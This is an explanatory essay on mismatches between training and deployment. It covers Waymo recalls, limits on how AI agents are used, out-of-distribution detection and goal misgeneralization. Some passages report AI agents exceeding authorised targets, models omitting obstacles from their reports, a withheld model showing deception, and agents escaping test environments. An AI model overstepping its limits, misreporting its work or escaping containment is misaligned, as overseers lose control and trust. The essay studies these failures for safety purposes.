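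Critics answer that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the total grows. They imagine a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, while each copy slightly reduces everyone's reproduction. If the environment can support only a fixed population, the gene spreads to every member, even if the species then goes extinct. Cannell replies that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. The critics respond that one can make any search look successful by picking an extreme result afterwards and calling it the target. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, by tailcalled, further complicates the choice of target by pointing out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than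 humans do.

The reply about hindsight is convincing, because a developer has to state the objective before training, and a large success at something else would not count. But Cannell's example is still useful against anyone who assumes that a gap between training and learned goals must end in disaster. Both sides can accept the weaker claim that learned goals can differ from the training objective. That claim no longer needs support from evolution, because the coin-collecting agent shows the same thing in a system with a known reward. Neither case shows how often more capable systems will diverge, or whether it would be better to change their surroundings or their goals.

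### When the label explains something

"Mismatch" could also describe so many failures that it explains none of them. In *My understanding of the alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey describes a "high-level distribution shift", in which the basic workings of a domain stay the same but the broader situation changes. For example, a model could remain competent but start committing fraud once it could get away with it. A commenter named Richard objected that everything is always undergoing distribution shift. He added that if an agent caused no catastrophes in training, any later catastrophe is a distribution shift by definition. He compared this to blaming dangerous human behaviour on people now living in different places from their ancestors.

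Dewey replied that in most cases of harmful behaviour, either the model already behaved that way in training and nobody recognised the harm, or its training did not include a similar enough situation. This distinction is useful because better evaluation addresses the first case, and wider training or narrower use may address the second. But it does not fully answer Richard, because "not similar enough" is too easy to say after a failure, when people can always find some difference between training and use.

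To make the label informative, a developer has to name the changed feature that matters and then test it. The system should do well by a stated measure in the reference conditions, do worse when only that feature changes, and recover when someone changes it back. Two experiments came close to this, and either could have shown its explanation to be wrong. Horváth's team measured the polarised light, tested which surfaces the insects chose and then altered the panels. For the sphere-visiting agent, researchers swapped the expert partner for one that went the wrong way.

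Such a test also requires holding the system fixed. Richard imagined a model that stays in the same environment but becomes more intelligent during training, until it realises that it could turn against its operators. If the new version would misbehave in the old situations too, restoring earlier conditions would not help. Under the schema, this is not a mismatch, because only the system changed.

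In Richard's other example, which is harder to deal with, humans developed in their ancestral environment the skills and goals that make them dangerous to other species, then used them to change that environment. Dewey is right that a shift took place, and suggests that an imaginary designer could have kept humans in a sandbox. But the shift resulted from what humans could already do and wanted to do, so they would have changed their surroundings again unless the sandbox held.

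## When is it enough to limit where and how a system is used?

A sandbox is an extreme version of a common remedy, which is to restrict how a system is used without changing the system itself. Driverless cars are the most developed example. A car may drive itself only within its operational design domain, a set of conditions that covers the area, types of road, weather, time of day and range of speeds. A company might let its cars drive on city streets in any weather but snow, and it can narrow that permission the same day without retraining anything.

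Limiting use is enough only if the operators know where the system fails, can enforce a boundary around those situations and can do without the system everywhere inside it. The system must also not get around the boundary or persuade someone to move it. In practice, operators fail to exclude some dangerous situations, exclude some safe ones, or do both. The first error can still lead to harm, and the second loses useful service.

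### Robotaxis and closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had trouble with several of these conditions in 2026. It had widened its cars' domain cautiously. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that its cars drove on California's highways for years before it offered the public freeway rides in November 2025.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes what went wrong the following spring. One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognized and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction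 was under way.

According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car with the second fault might see the cones and still drive between them. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents both kinds of error, so Waymo could impose a new restriction on 19 May, before it had worked out the root causes.

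Waymo then changed the software as well. From 16 June, it installed an update that made the cars better at recognising construction zones, ranked those zones higher among freeway hazards and slowed the cars whenever they detected that they might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made more help available from remote staff. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

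The problem came back in the autumn. Eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to a later recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo issued another update on 6 November, but three days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. At the end of November it was still working on a lasting remedy, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the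 autumn incidents.

The company had narrowed the domain, changed the software, widened the domain again and then had to narrow it once more. The recall notices describe 13 entries in April and May and 11 in the autumn, but do not give the number of miles the cars drove on freeways in either period. So the June update may have made each mile safer, but it did not make freeway driving safe enough for the regulator.

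Waymo would have lost very little by excluding only closed lanes, but a car has to recognise a closed lane to stay out of it, and Waymo's cars could not do that reliably. The company can mark planned roadworks on a map in advance, but not a crew that arrives unannounced or a moving police roadblock. In November one car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo can enforce a ban on all freeways almost perfectly because it needs only an ordinary map, but the ban also rules out every freeway trip that would have been uneventful, including the quick route to San Francisco's airport.

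### Floods and school buses

Keeping a driverless car away from floods is harder than keeping it off freeways. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would have added little unless it also made the car stop.

That same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It called this an interim remedy. About a month later, another car stopped in flood water in Atlanta, as the Miami Herald reported. Waymo then suspended its whole service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, according to SFist (2026). The company knew what kind of situation was dangerous but could not predict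 precisely enough when and where one would arise, so it ended up excluding entire cities.

School buses are easier to avoid because they run on a timetable. In 2025 Austin's school district counted 19 times that a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus, and it asked the company to keep its cars off the road at certain times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo would comply and whether it had a software fix. Waymo changed the software, and every affected car had the update by the time the company filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that December.

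In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it is investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Keeping its cars off the road at those times would have cost Waymo some morning and afternoon business, but the rule would have been simple to enforce. In hindsight it looks like the better choice, at least until the new software had been shown to work.

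Someone other than the operator can also set the boundary. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, officials can declare a temporary zone during an emergency that driverless cars must stay out of, or leave if they are already inside. A company may have its permit restricted or suspended if its cars don't comply. This could cover a fire or crash that can't be mapped in advance, if the order reaches the cars in time and they can find a way out.

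### Intended use in medicine

Regulators similarly limit medical software through its intended use, a statement of the patients and purposes it is for. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist, and no doctor needs to read the images. The program is for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with this eye disease, and clinics have to take the photographs with one model of camera. They should not use it for pregnant patients, in whom the disease can progress quickly, or for people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision.

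In a trial of 900 patients, IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The limits on its use help keep these figures relevant. For instance, requiring the same camera makes the images in ordinary clinics resemble those in the trial, which brings the deployment distribution closer to the reference distribution.

A product's intended use mostly describes where someone has shown that it works, so keeping to that use can protect patients even if nobody knows exactly where the product fails. For example, a clinic can send a pregnant patient to an eye specialist without knowing how IDx-DR performs in pregnancy. This restriction is acceptable in a city with plenty of specialists, but less so where the alternative to IDx-DR is no examination at all.

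Enforcement is weaker than for a robotaxi. American doctors may use an authorised device outside its stated purpose if they judge that this will help a patient. The program receives only photographs, so clinic staff must ask about pregnancy and symptoms. A busy clinic can use the program outside its stated purpose without anyone deciding to.

### Permissions and instructions for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by using software tools, and its operators can limit which tools it has and what it may do with them. A company might let a coding agent edit one project but withhold the password to the customer database. An unfamiliar request might still confuse the agent, but the agent would be much less likely to damage the database. Like the freeway ban, this limit does not depend on the system's judgement.

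It is much riskier to leave the password within reach and tell the agent not to use it. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to work that ranged from the data in its early training to the way the company graded its behaviour in reinforcement learning. A stated limit became more dependable because OpenAI had changed the model itself, so the result is also evidence for repairing systems. It would still be unwise to remove the outside controls now. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra still received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

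An instruction may be enough for a less dangerous fault. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two new models that took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who isn't told about the file may rely on a result that leaves out its contents. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions.

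A standing instruction becomes part of the input the model receives with each task, so using one to remedy a failure changes the environment. It suited this case well because OpenAI had located the fault through testing, it controls the instructions Codex sends to the model, and a few more lines of text would barely burden users.

The success also suggests that the models were able to report obstacles and often just needed a reminder. An instruction would be less reliable against a model that concealed obstacles to look successful, because the same goal could lead it to ignore the instruction or follow only its wording. The remedy also applies only in Codex, just as a lighting ordinance protects hatchlings only on the beaches it covers. A customer who runs the same model in other software, without the added instructions, will presumably see more of the original omissions.

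### Staged and withheld release

If developers do not know where a model will fail, they can limit who uses it while they find out. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, when it published four versions of increasing size over about nine months and looked for signs of misuse between releases. For a similar purpose, Waymo drove on highways for years before it carried the public. Releasing a system in stages works best for failures frequent enough to show up in a small trial and mild enough that the trial does little harm. It gives much less warning of failures that occur once in a million uses or only when a great many people use the system at once.

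A developer can also decide not to release a model at all. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Limiting such a model to fewer tasks would be a poor remedy, because it might not stay within those limits either.

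Withholding the model protected the public from failures OpenAI had not yet found as well as from those it had. It also meant that nobody outside the company could use the model. OpenAI could accept that for a while. As with the freeway ban, the restriction gave the company time for other work, and in November it released a changed system, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead.

Some developers are considering a more lasting restriction. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that many no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back.

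Anthropic's reply is right about the mismatch. An internal model still has a deployment distribution, made up of whatever the company's staff ask it to do. Staff may give it access that few outside customers could offer, such as to source code, computing clusters or the training of its successors. Restricting a model to internal use removes many users and opportunities for misuse, but it can leave the model working where a serious failure would matter most. To make internal use safe, the company would also need to limit the model's permissions.

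Limits on where and how a system is used have to hold up against the system's own actions. A Waymo car may drive into a closed lane by mistake, but it does not study the map for gaps or ask an engineer to redraw it. An agent that can write software and correspond with people could look for gaps in its limits and ask people to change them in order to complete a task. OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report in December 2026.

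Operators can respond with stronger barriers, fewer permissions and closer supervision. But a barrier that held against one model may not hold against a more capable successor, so operators have to test it against each new model. If a model behaves well only because it cannot get out, they have little reason to relax the limits later. A system can also undermine a limit without escaping. If it gradually changes its users' habits, the conditions approved for its use can become out of date even while it stays within them.

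## Can a system recognise inputs unlike its training data?

A ban on freeways works because people can mark the banned roads in advance, but they can't do that for a flash flood or an unannounced road crew. The system would have to notice the unfamiliar situation itself and stop before it does harm. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Software can detect many such inputs, most reliably those that look nothing like the training data. It often misses those that share features with familiar inputs, and it also flags some familiar inputs by mistake.

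### How a detector works

Most detectors score each input by how familiar it seems. If the score is below a threshold, the system handles that input differently.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into aeroplanes, cats and trucks. For each photograph x, it computes one number per class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The simplest familiarity score is the largest of them, the maximum softmax probability:

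s(x) = max_c p(y = c | x)

If the network gives a photograph a 97% probability of being a cat, the score is 0.97. If it gives 40% to cat, 35% to truck and 25% to aeroplane, the score is 0.40, and the detector flags the photograph as one that may be unlike the training data.

Another common score uses the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before it assigns probabilities. Photographs of the same class tend to have similar features, so they form a cluster. Let e(x) be the features of a new photograph, μ_c the average features of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how features vary within the classes. The score based on the Mahalanobis distance is then

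s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

This score measures the distance to the nearest cluster, with a minus sign so that distant photographs score low. The Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which familiar photographs vary a lot.

Developers can set the threshold with familiar inputs held back from training, for example at a level that 95% of those inputs exceed. They can then expect false alarms on about 5% of familiar inputs. They can't set the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector will catch, because those inputs haven't arrived yet.

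Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

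When the score is too low, the system can refuse the task, hand it to a person or do something safer, such as pulling over. The Waymo car that slowed down at a flooded road and then kept going had detected the danger but lacked an adequate response. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate computers and robots, argues that the right response depends on more than how uncertain the agent is. When slightly in doubt, an agent might reasonably try an action it can undo, but it should stop before an irreversible one. It should also consider whether a second look would resolve the doubt and be worth the effort.

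### What the scores actually measure

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither kind of score measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the input's features are, and the softmax probability measures how uncertain the network is about which of its training classes the input belongs to. An input from outside the training distribution can have ordinary features and still be classified with confidence.

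A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks told them apart with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. People can easily tell a dog from all three, but the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

A cleverer formula might seem to be the answer, so Li and colleagues tested how much any formula could achieve. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and computed features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the two groups. The oracle has an unfair advantage because it learns from examples of the very inputs it must detect. On the harder image sets it still made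 many mistakes. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error, one minus the oracle's AUROC, as irreducible, since the features do not contain the information needed to remove it. (The oracle is linear, so a more flexible classifier might extract somewhat more.)

Ordinary detectors fall well short of the oracle, partly because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty. When the researchers kept only the most useful features for a given set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features for one set made detection worse on others, so to choose the right features, a developer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

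Confidence scores can be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. A network can be unsure how to label a photograph of several objects, even though it trained on many such photographs. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to separate these photographs from unfamiliar images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about striped textures, which were new to them, as about familiar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks.

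The results for text were even worse. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, its confidence scores did not flag over 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset and over 92% from another. However, the first dataset sets the same kind of task with different sentences, so BART may have answered many of those examples correctly, in which case not flagging them wasn't necessarily a failure.

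### Can better training fix the detector?

Larger networks with broader training detect more unfamiliar inputs because they learn features that the training of smaller networks did not require, but progress is slow on hard cases. The largest network Li and colleagues tested, trained on images from across the internet, still had more than 5% irreducible error on one ImageNet test.

Developers can also train a network on unfamiliar examples so that it assigns them low confidence. This improved detection on most of the benchmarks, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. That loss can outweigh the gain. For example, a hospital with a new scanner would usually rather have its slightly different images read correctly than rejected.

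Adding a "something else" class worked only for inputs that resembled its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the familiar classes.

Some researchers instead measure uncertainty about the network, for instance by training several networks and checking how much their predictions differ. But training on more data of the same kind makes the predictions more alike, even for inputs that are still just as unlike the training data. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, more training data made this kind of detector worse.

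Flagging inputs that are improbable under the training distribution can fail even when the system estimates their probability, p(x), perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), not on p(x) alone. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same probability, but if both kinds of input are equally common, −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 probably isn't. The best detector here flags large numbers. A model that wrongly placed the familiar data far to the left would detect unfamiliar inputs better than the correct model, because it would give large numbers the lowest probability.

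### When detection can succeed

These experiments don't settle whether a future method could avoid all the problems. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no method that learns only from familiar examples can succeed in every case, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between the two. A detector that accepts only inputs it has already seen will reject almost everything, but accepting more risks letting in unfamiliar inputs.

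They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. It applies when the possible boundaries are varied enough and the inputs on each side can occur in any proportions. Under those conditions, no fixed number of training examples guarantees an accurate detector in every case. The prospects improve if the developer can rely on something more:

| What the developer knows | Will enough examples eventually suffice? | Can the developer say how many in advance? |
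|---|---|---|
| The two kinds of input never coincide | Not always | Not always |
| They are at least a known distance apart | Yes | If the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size |
| They never coincide, and the probability density of one kind is smooth to a known degree | Yes | If the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size |
| They never coincide, and the familiar inputs have a density and fill a region without dents or holes | Yes | Not always |

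If a known distance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, a detector can accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate.

It is hard to find a measure of distance that separates unfamiliar inputs from the training data. The three-class network's features did not separate dogs from cats at all. But Garov and Chaudhuri, who are more hopeful than Li and colleagues, suggest that detectors may do reasonably well in practice because real data is less difficult than the theoretical worst cases in which they fail.

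*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar limit, that no detector is best against every possible source of unfamiliar inputs. It therefore sets a narrower task, finding the region that the training data occupies and flagging everything outside it. In its experiments, the best method depended on how the network had learned its features. Detectors that look for regular patterns, such as those based on the Mahalanobis distance, did best on networks first trained on a large general collection of images. Detectors that look for abnormal behaviour, such as low confidence, were more competitive on networks trained only for the task. A detector's score on one network is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on another.

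### Language models: drifting prompts

Chatbots have to handle prompts that change over time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this with WildChat, a collection of about a million real prompts sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained small language models on prompts from one period, group of users or region, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o then judged whether each model's answers were better than those of a model trained on data that matched the test.

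| How the test prompts differed | Similarity to the training prompts | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later in time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

MAUVE, which measures the similarity between two collections of text, averaged 0.96 for random samples of the same prompts, so all three shifts were substantial. Seegmiller and Preum report an average loss of 73%, meaning that the models lost 73% of the comparisons, not that their answers became 73% worse.

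The size of the shift was a poor guide to the harm. The models lost about twice as often on prompts from a different group of users as on later prompts, even though the different group's prompts were, if anything, closer to the training prompts. The design may explain part of this, since both models in the comparison over time had trained on prompts from the early months. But a developer who monitored only how much the prompts had changed could easily have worried more about the less harmful shift.

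Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, barely reflected any of the shifts. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that models were trained on so much text earlier that few prompts are hard for them to predict. In the researchers' samples, later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions, but each sentence of such a prompt can still be ordinary English.

### Language models: knowing when they don't know

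A question can also look familiar but concern a fact the model never learned. For factual questions, checking whether the model has learned the answer is often more useful than checking whether the question is unusual.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly, rather than declining or giving a partial answer, out of all those it did not answer correctly. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest rate, at 4%.

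Capable models don't have to guess often. When Argon appeared in September, it matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' overall index, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of only 8%.

A low rate can mislead as well, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The benchmark's net score therefore subtracts wrong answers from right ones and leaves refusals out. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and guesses on more than half of those it can't answer. A model that knew half the answers and guessed on a quarter of the rest would give about as many wrong answers and be much less useful. The frequency of wrong answers and the harm they do are what matter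 to a user.

### What is an imperfect detector worth?

Suppose a system receives 10,000 tasks, of which 2% are unfamiliar. It fails on 10% of the unfamiliar tasks and 0.1% of the familiar ones. A detector flags 80% of the unfamiliar tasks and mistakenly flags 5% of the familiar ones, and the system refuses every flagged task.

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks attempted | 200 | 40 |
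| Failures on these | 20 | 4 |
| Familiar tasks attempted | 9,800 | 9,310 |
| Failures on these | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| All failures | about 30 | about 13 |
| Refusals | 0 | 650 |

The detector prevents more than half the failures, whereas refusing 650 tasks at random would still have left about 28. But 490 of its 650 refusals are needless because the tasks were familiar, and 144 of the 160 unfamiliar tasks it refuses would have gone well. The system therefore refuses about 40 tasks for each failure it avoids, which is worthwhile if a failure means a car in a flood but excessive if it means a badly formatted spreadsheet.

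People who have to deal with the refusals may also start to approve them without looking. If they do, the failures come back.

The detector in this example is good, with an AUROC of about 0.96 if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. The confidence scores that Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet caught fewer than 40% of unfamiliar images at the same false-alarm rate. A detector that caught 40% would reduce failures only to about 21 and would still produce 570 refusals.

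The calculation also assumes that the detector is equally good at catching unfamiliar tasks that would fail and those that would go well, which may not be true. The 40 unfamiliar tasks it misses are the ones that look most familiar, and a system may be most likely to go wrong when it mistakes a new situation for an old one. If all 20 failures on unfamiliar tasks were among those 40, the detector would reduce total failures only from about 30 to 29.

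### When the danger looks familiar

The coin-collecting agent described earlier, which learned to run right, is an example of this. When the coin is somewhere else, running right is no harder than before, and the agent's proxy goal still fully determines its actions. The agent can therefore be confident even though it is wrong.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent would do better if it could ask for help. The help came from a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in varying places, which chose the next move when asked. In one set of experiments, the first agent asked whenever it was unsure which move to make. The researchers tried five measures of this uncertainty on 1,000 levels, and with each one the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help.

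But the agent usually asked for help too late. It usually ran past the coin without asking, although the coin's position was the one thing that had changed, and began asking repeatedly only at the far wall, where the coin had always been. An agent that asked at random moments did significantly better with the same number of requests, probably because some came early enough for the helper to steer it to the coin. Methods based on unusual observations instead of uncertain moves did only about as well as random requests.

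To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs to decide when to call the helper. They trained both on the test levels, which a real developer could rarely do. The program that received the screen image called for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal features, and called for help more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). It had learned to call for help near ledges, where coins often lay. Apparently the agent's features did not represent the coin, just as the three-class network's features did not separate dogs from cats. A detector that relies on those features alone cannot detect that the coin has moved.

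An input's novelty doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. A game level with a new background is unfamiliar but may be harmless, while one with a misplaced coin can look routine to the agent and cause it to fail.

Asking for help still removes part of the risk. Every method that Trinh and colleagues tried did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely. Random requests also worked, which suggests that people could reduce risk by checking some of a system's work at random times, whether or not a detector has flagged it. Such checks don't depend on the system recognising its own mistake, but they need a supervisor who knows the right answer, and the experiment didn't account for the supervisor's time.

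Researchers have since tried to improve the timing of these requests. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides test environments in which an agent must decide when to hand control to an expert it did not encounter during training. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained to request help using records of when past interventions had helped. In simulations and a trial with a physical robot, this reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novice operators more support without making experts perform worse. Because the method needs a history of similar difficulties, it should help more with recurring problems than with entirely new ones.

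Asking for help matters most when a system's mistakes would be too harmful for it to learn by trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that most learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful, and looks for conditions under which an agent with a supervisor can provably avoid irreparable harm. The timing of the request matters much more there than in the coin game. An agent that asks for help at the far wall can presumably still turn round and fetch the coin, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't recover it by asking for help afterwards.

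## Does a broader training distribution correct the learned goal?

An agent can learn from training levels in which the coin has moved, even if it cannot tell that the coin has moved. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of levels made the agent much less likely to run past it, and that more randomness helped further.

The original training had already been broad in other ways. The game generates new levels with different obstacles and enemies, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. This variety made the agent good at crossing levels, but only varying the coin's position gave it a reason to look for the coin.

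Scores can hide the problem. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent with the usual training still collected the coin in 59% of test levels. But an agent that chose randomly among moves to the right did only about four percentage points worse, presumably because the coin often lies on the way.

Varying the coin's position within only part of each level can be enough to correct the learned goal. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to collect them wherever they lay. The goal was harder to correct in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in one corner, then let the cheese appear in larger and larger regions around that corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer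 always worked.

In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. No training level had separated colour from shape, so even a correct reward could not determine which the agent would pursue. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training that is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations.

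### Levels that separate two goals

Training can correct a learned goal only if it includes situations in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues formalize this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

A level θ specifies everything that can vary, such as the walls of a maze and the position of the cheese. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its return V(π, θ) is the expected total reward in that level under the true goal, with later rewards counting slightly less. In the theorems, returns range from 0 to 1.

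- A level is **non-separating** if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
- A level is **separating**, with loss C, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the true goal.

Suppose the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the same path is shortest for both goals, so the level is non-separating. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner and stay there without touching the cheese. But moving the cheese behind a solid wall would not separate the goals, because no policy could reach it and all would do equally badly.

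Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β their share in use. The dangerous case is when α is small and β is large, because the agent's pursuit of the proxy rarely hurts its performance in training but often does in use.

### Average return and worst-case regret

Reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest average return over the training levels. In practice it stops a little short of the best possible average, by some tolerance ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy π meets this tolerance, is optimal for the proxy goal in use, and does badly there by the true goal:

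V(π, training) ≥ V\*(training) − ε

V(π, use) < V\*(use) − βC

Here V(π, training) and V(π, use) are averages over the levels in each distribution, and V\* is the best average any policy could achieve.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-separating levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In use, it loses more than C on a share β of levels.

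The alternative is to aim for the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the best return achievable in a level and the return that the policy gets:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Training for minimax expected regret searches for the policy that does best against an adversary that picks the levels where each policy's regret is highest. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so the adversary will pick those levels even if they were originally very rare.

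For this aim, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret satisfies

V(π, use) ≥ V\*(use) − ε

If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on any level, and therefore on any mixture of levels, regardless of α and β.

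Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, separating levels make up 2% of training and 90% of use, and an agent that pursues the proxy loses more than 0.8 on each.

| | Average loss in training | Average loss in use |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere | Between 0.016 and 0.02 | More than 0.72 |
| Any policy that meets the regret tolerance | At most 0.05 | At most 0.05 |

Average-return training permits the policy in the top row because its loss of 0.02 is within the tolerance. Minimax-regret training rules it out because its regret on a separating level is more than 0.8. The policy in the bottom row could have the lower average score in training, so a developer who compared only averages might choose the wrong policy.

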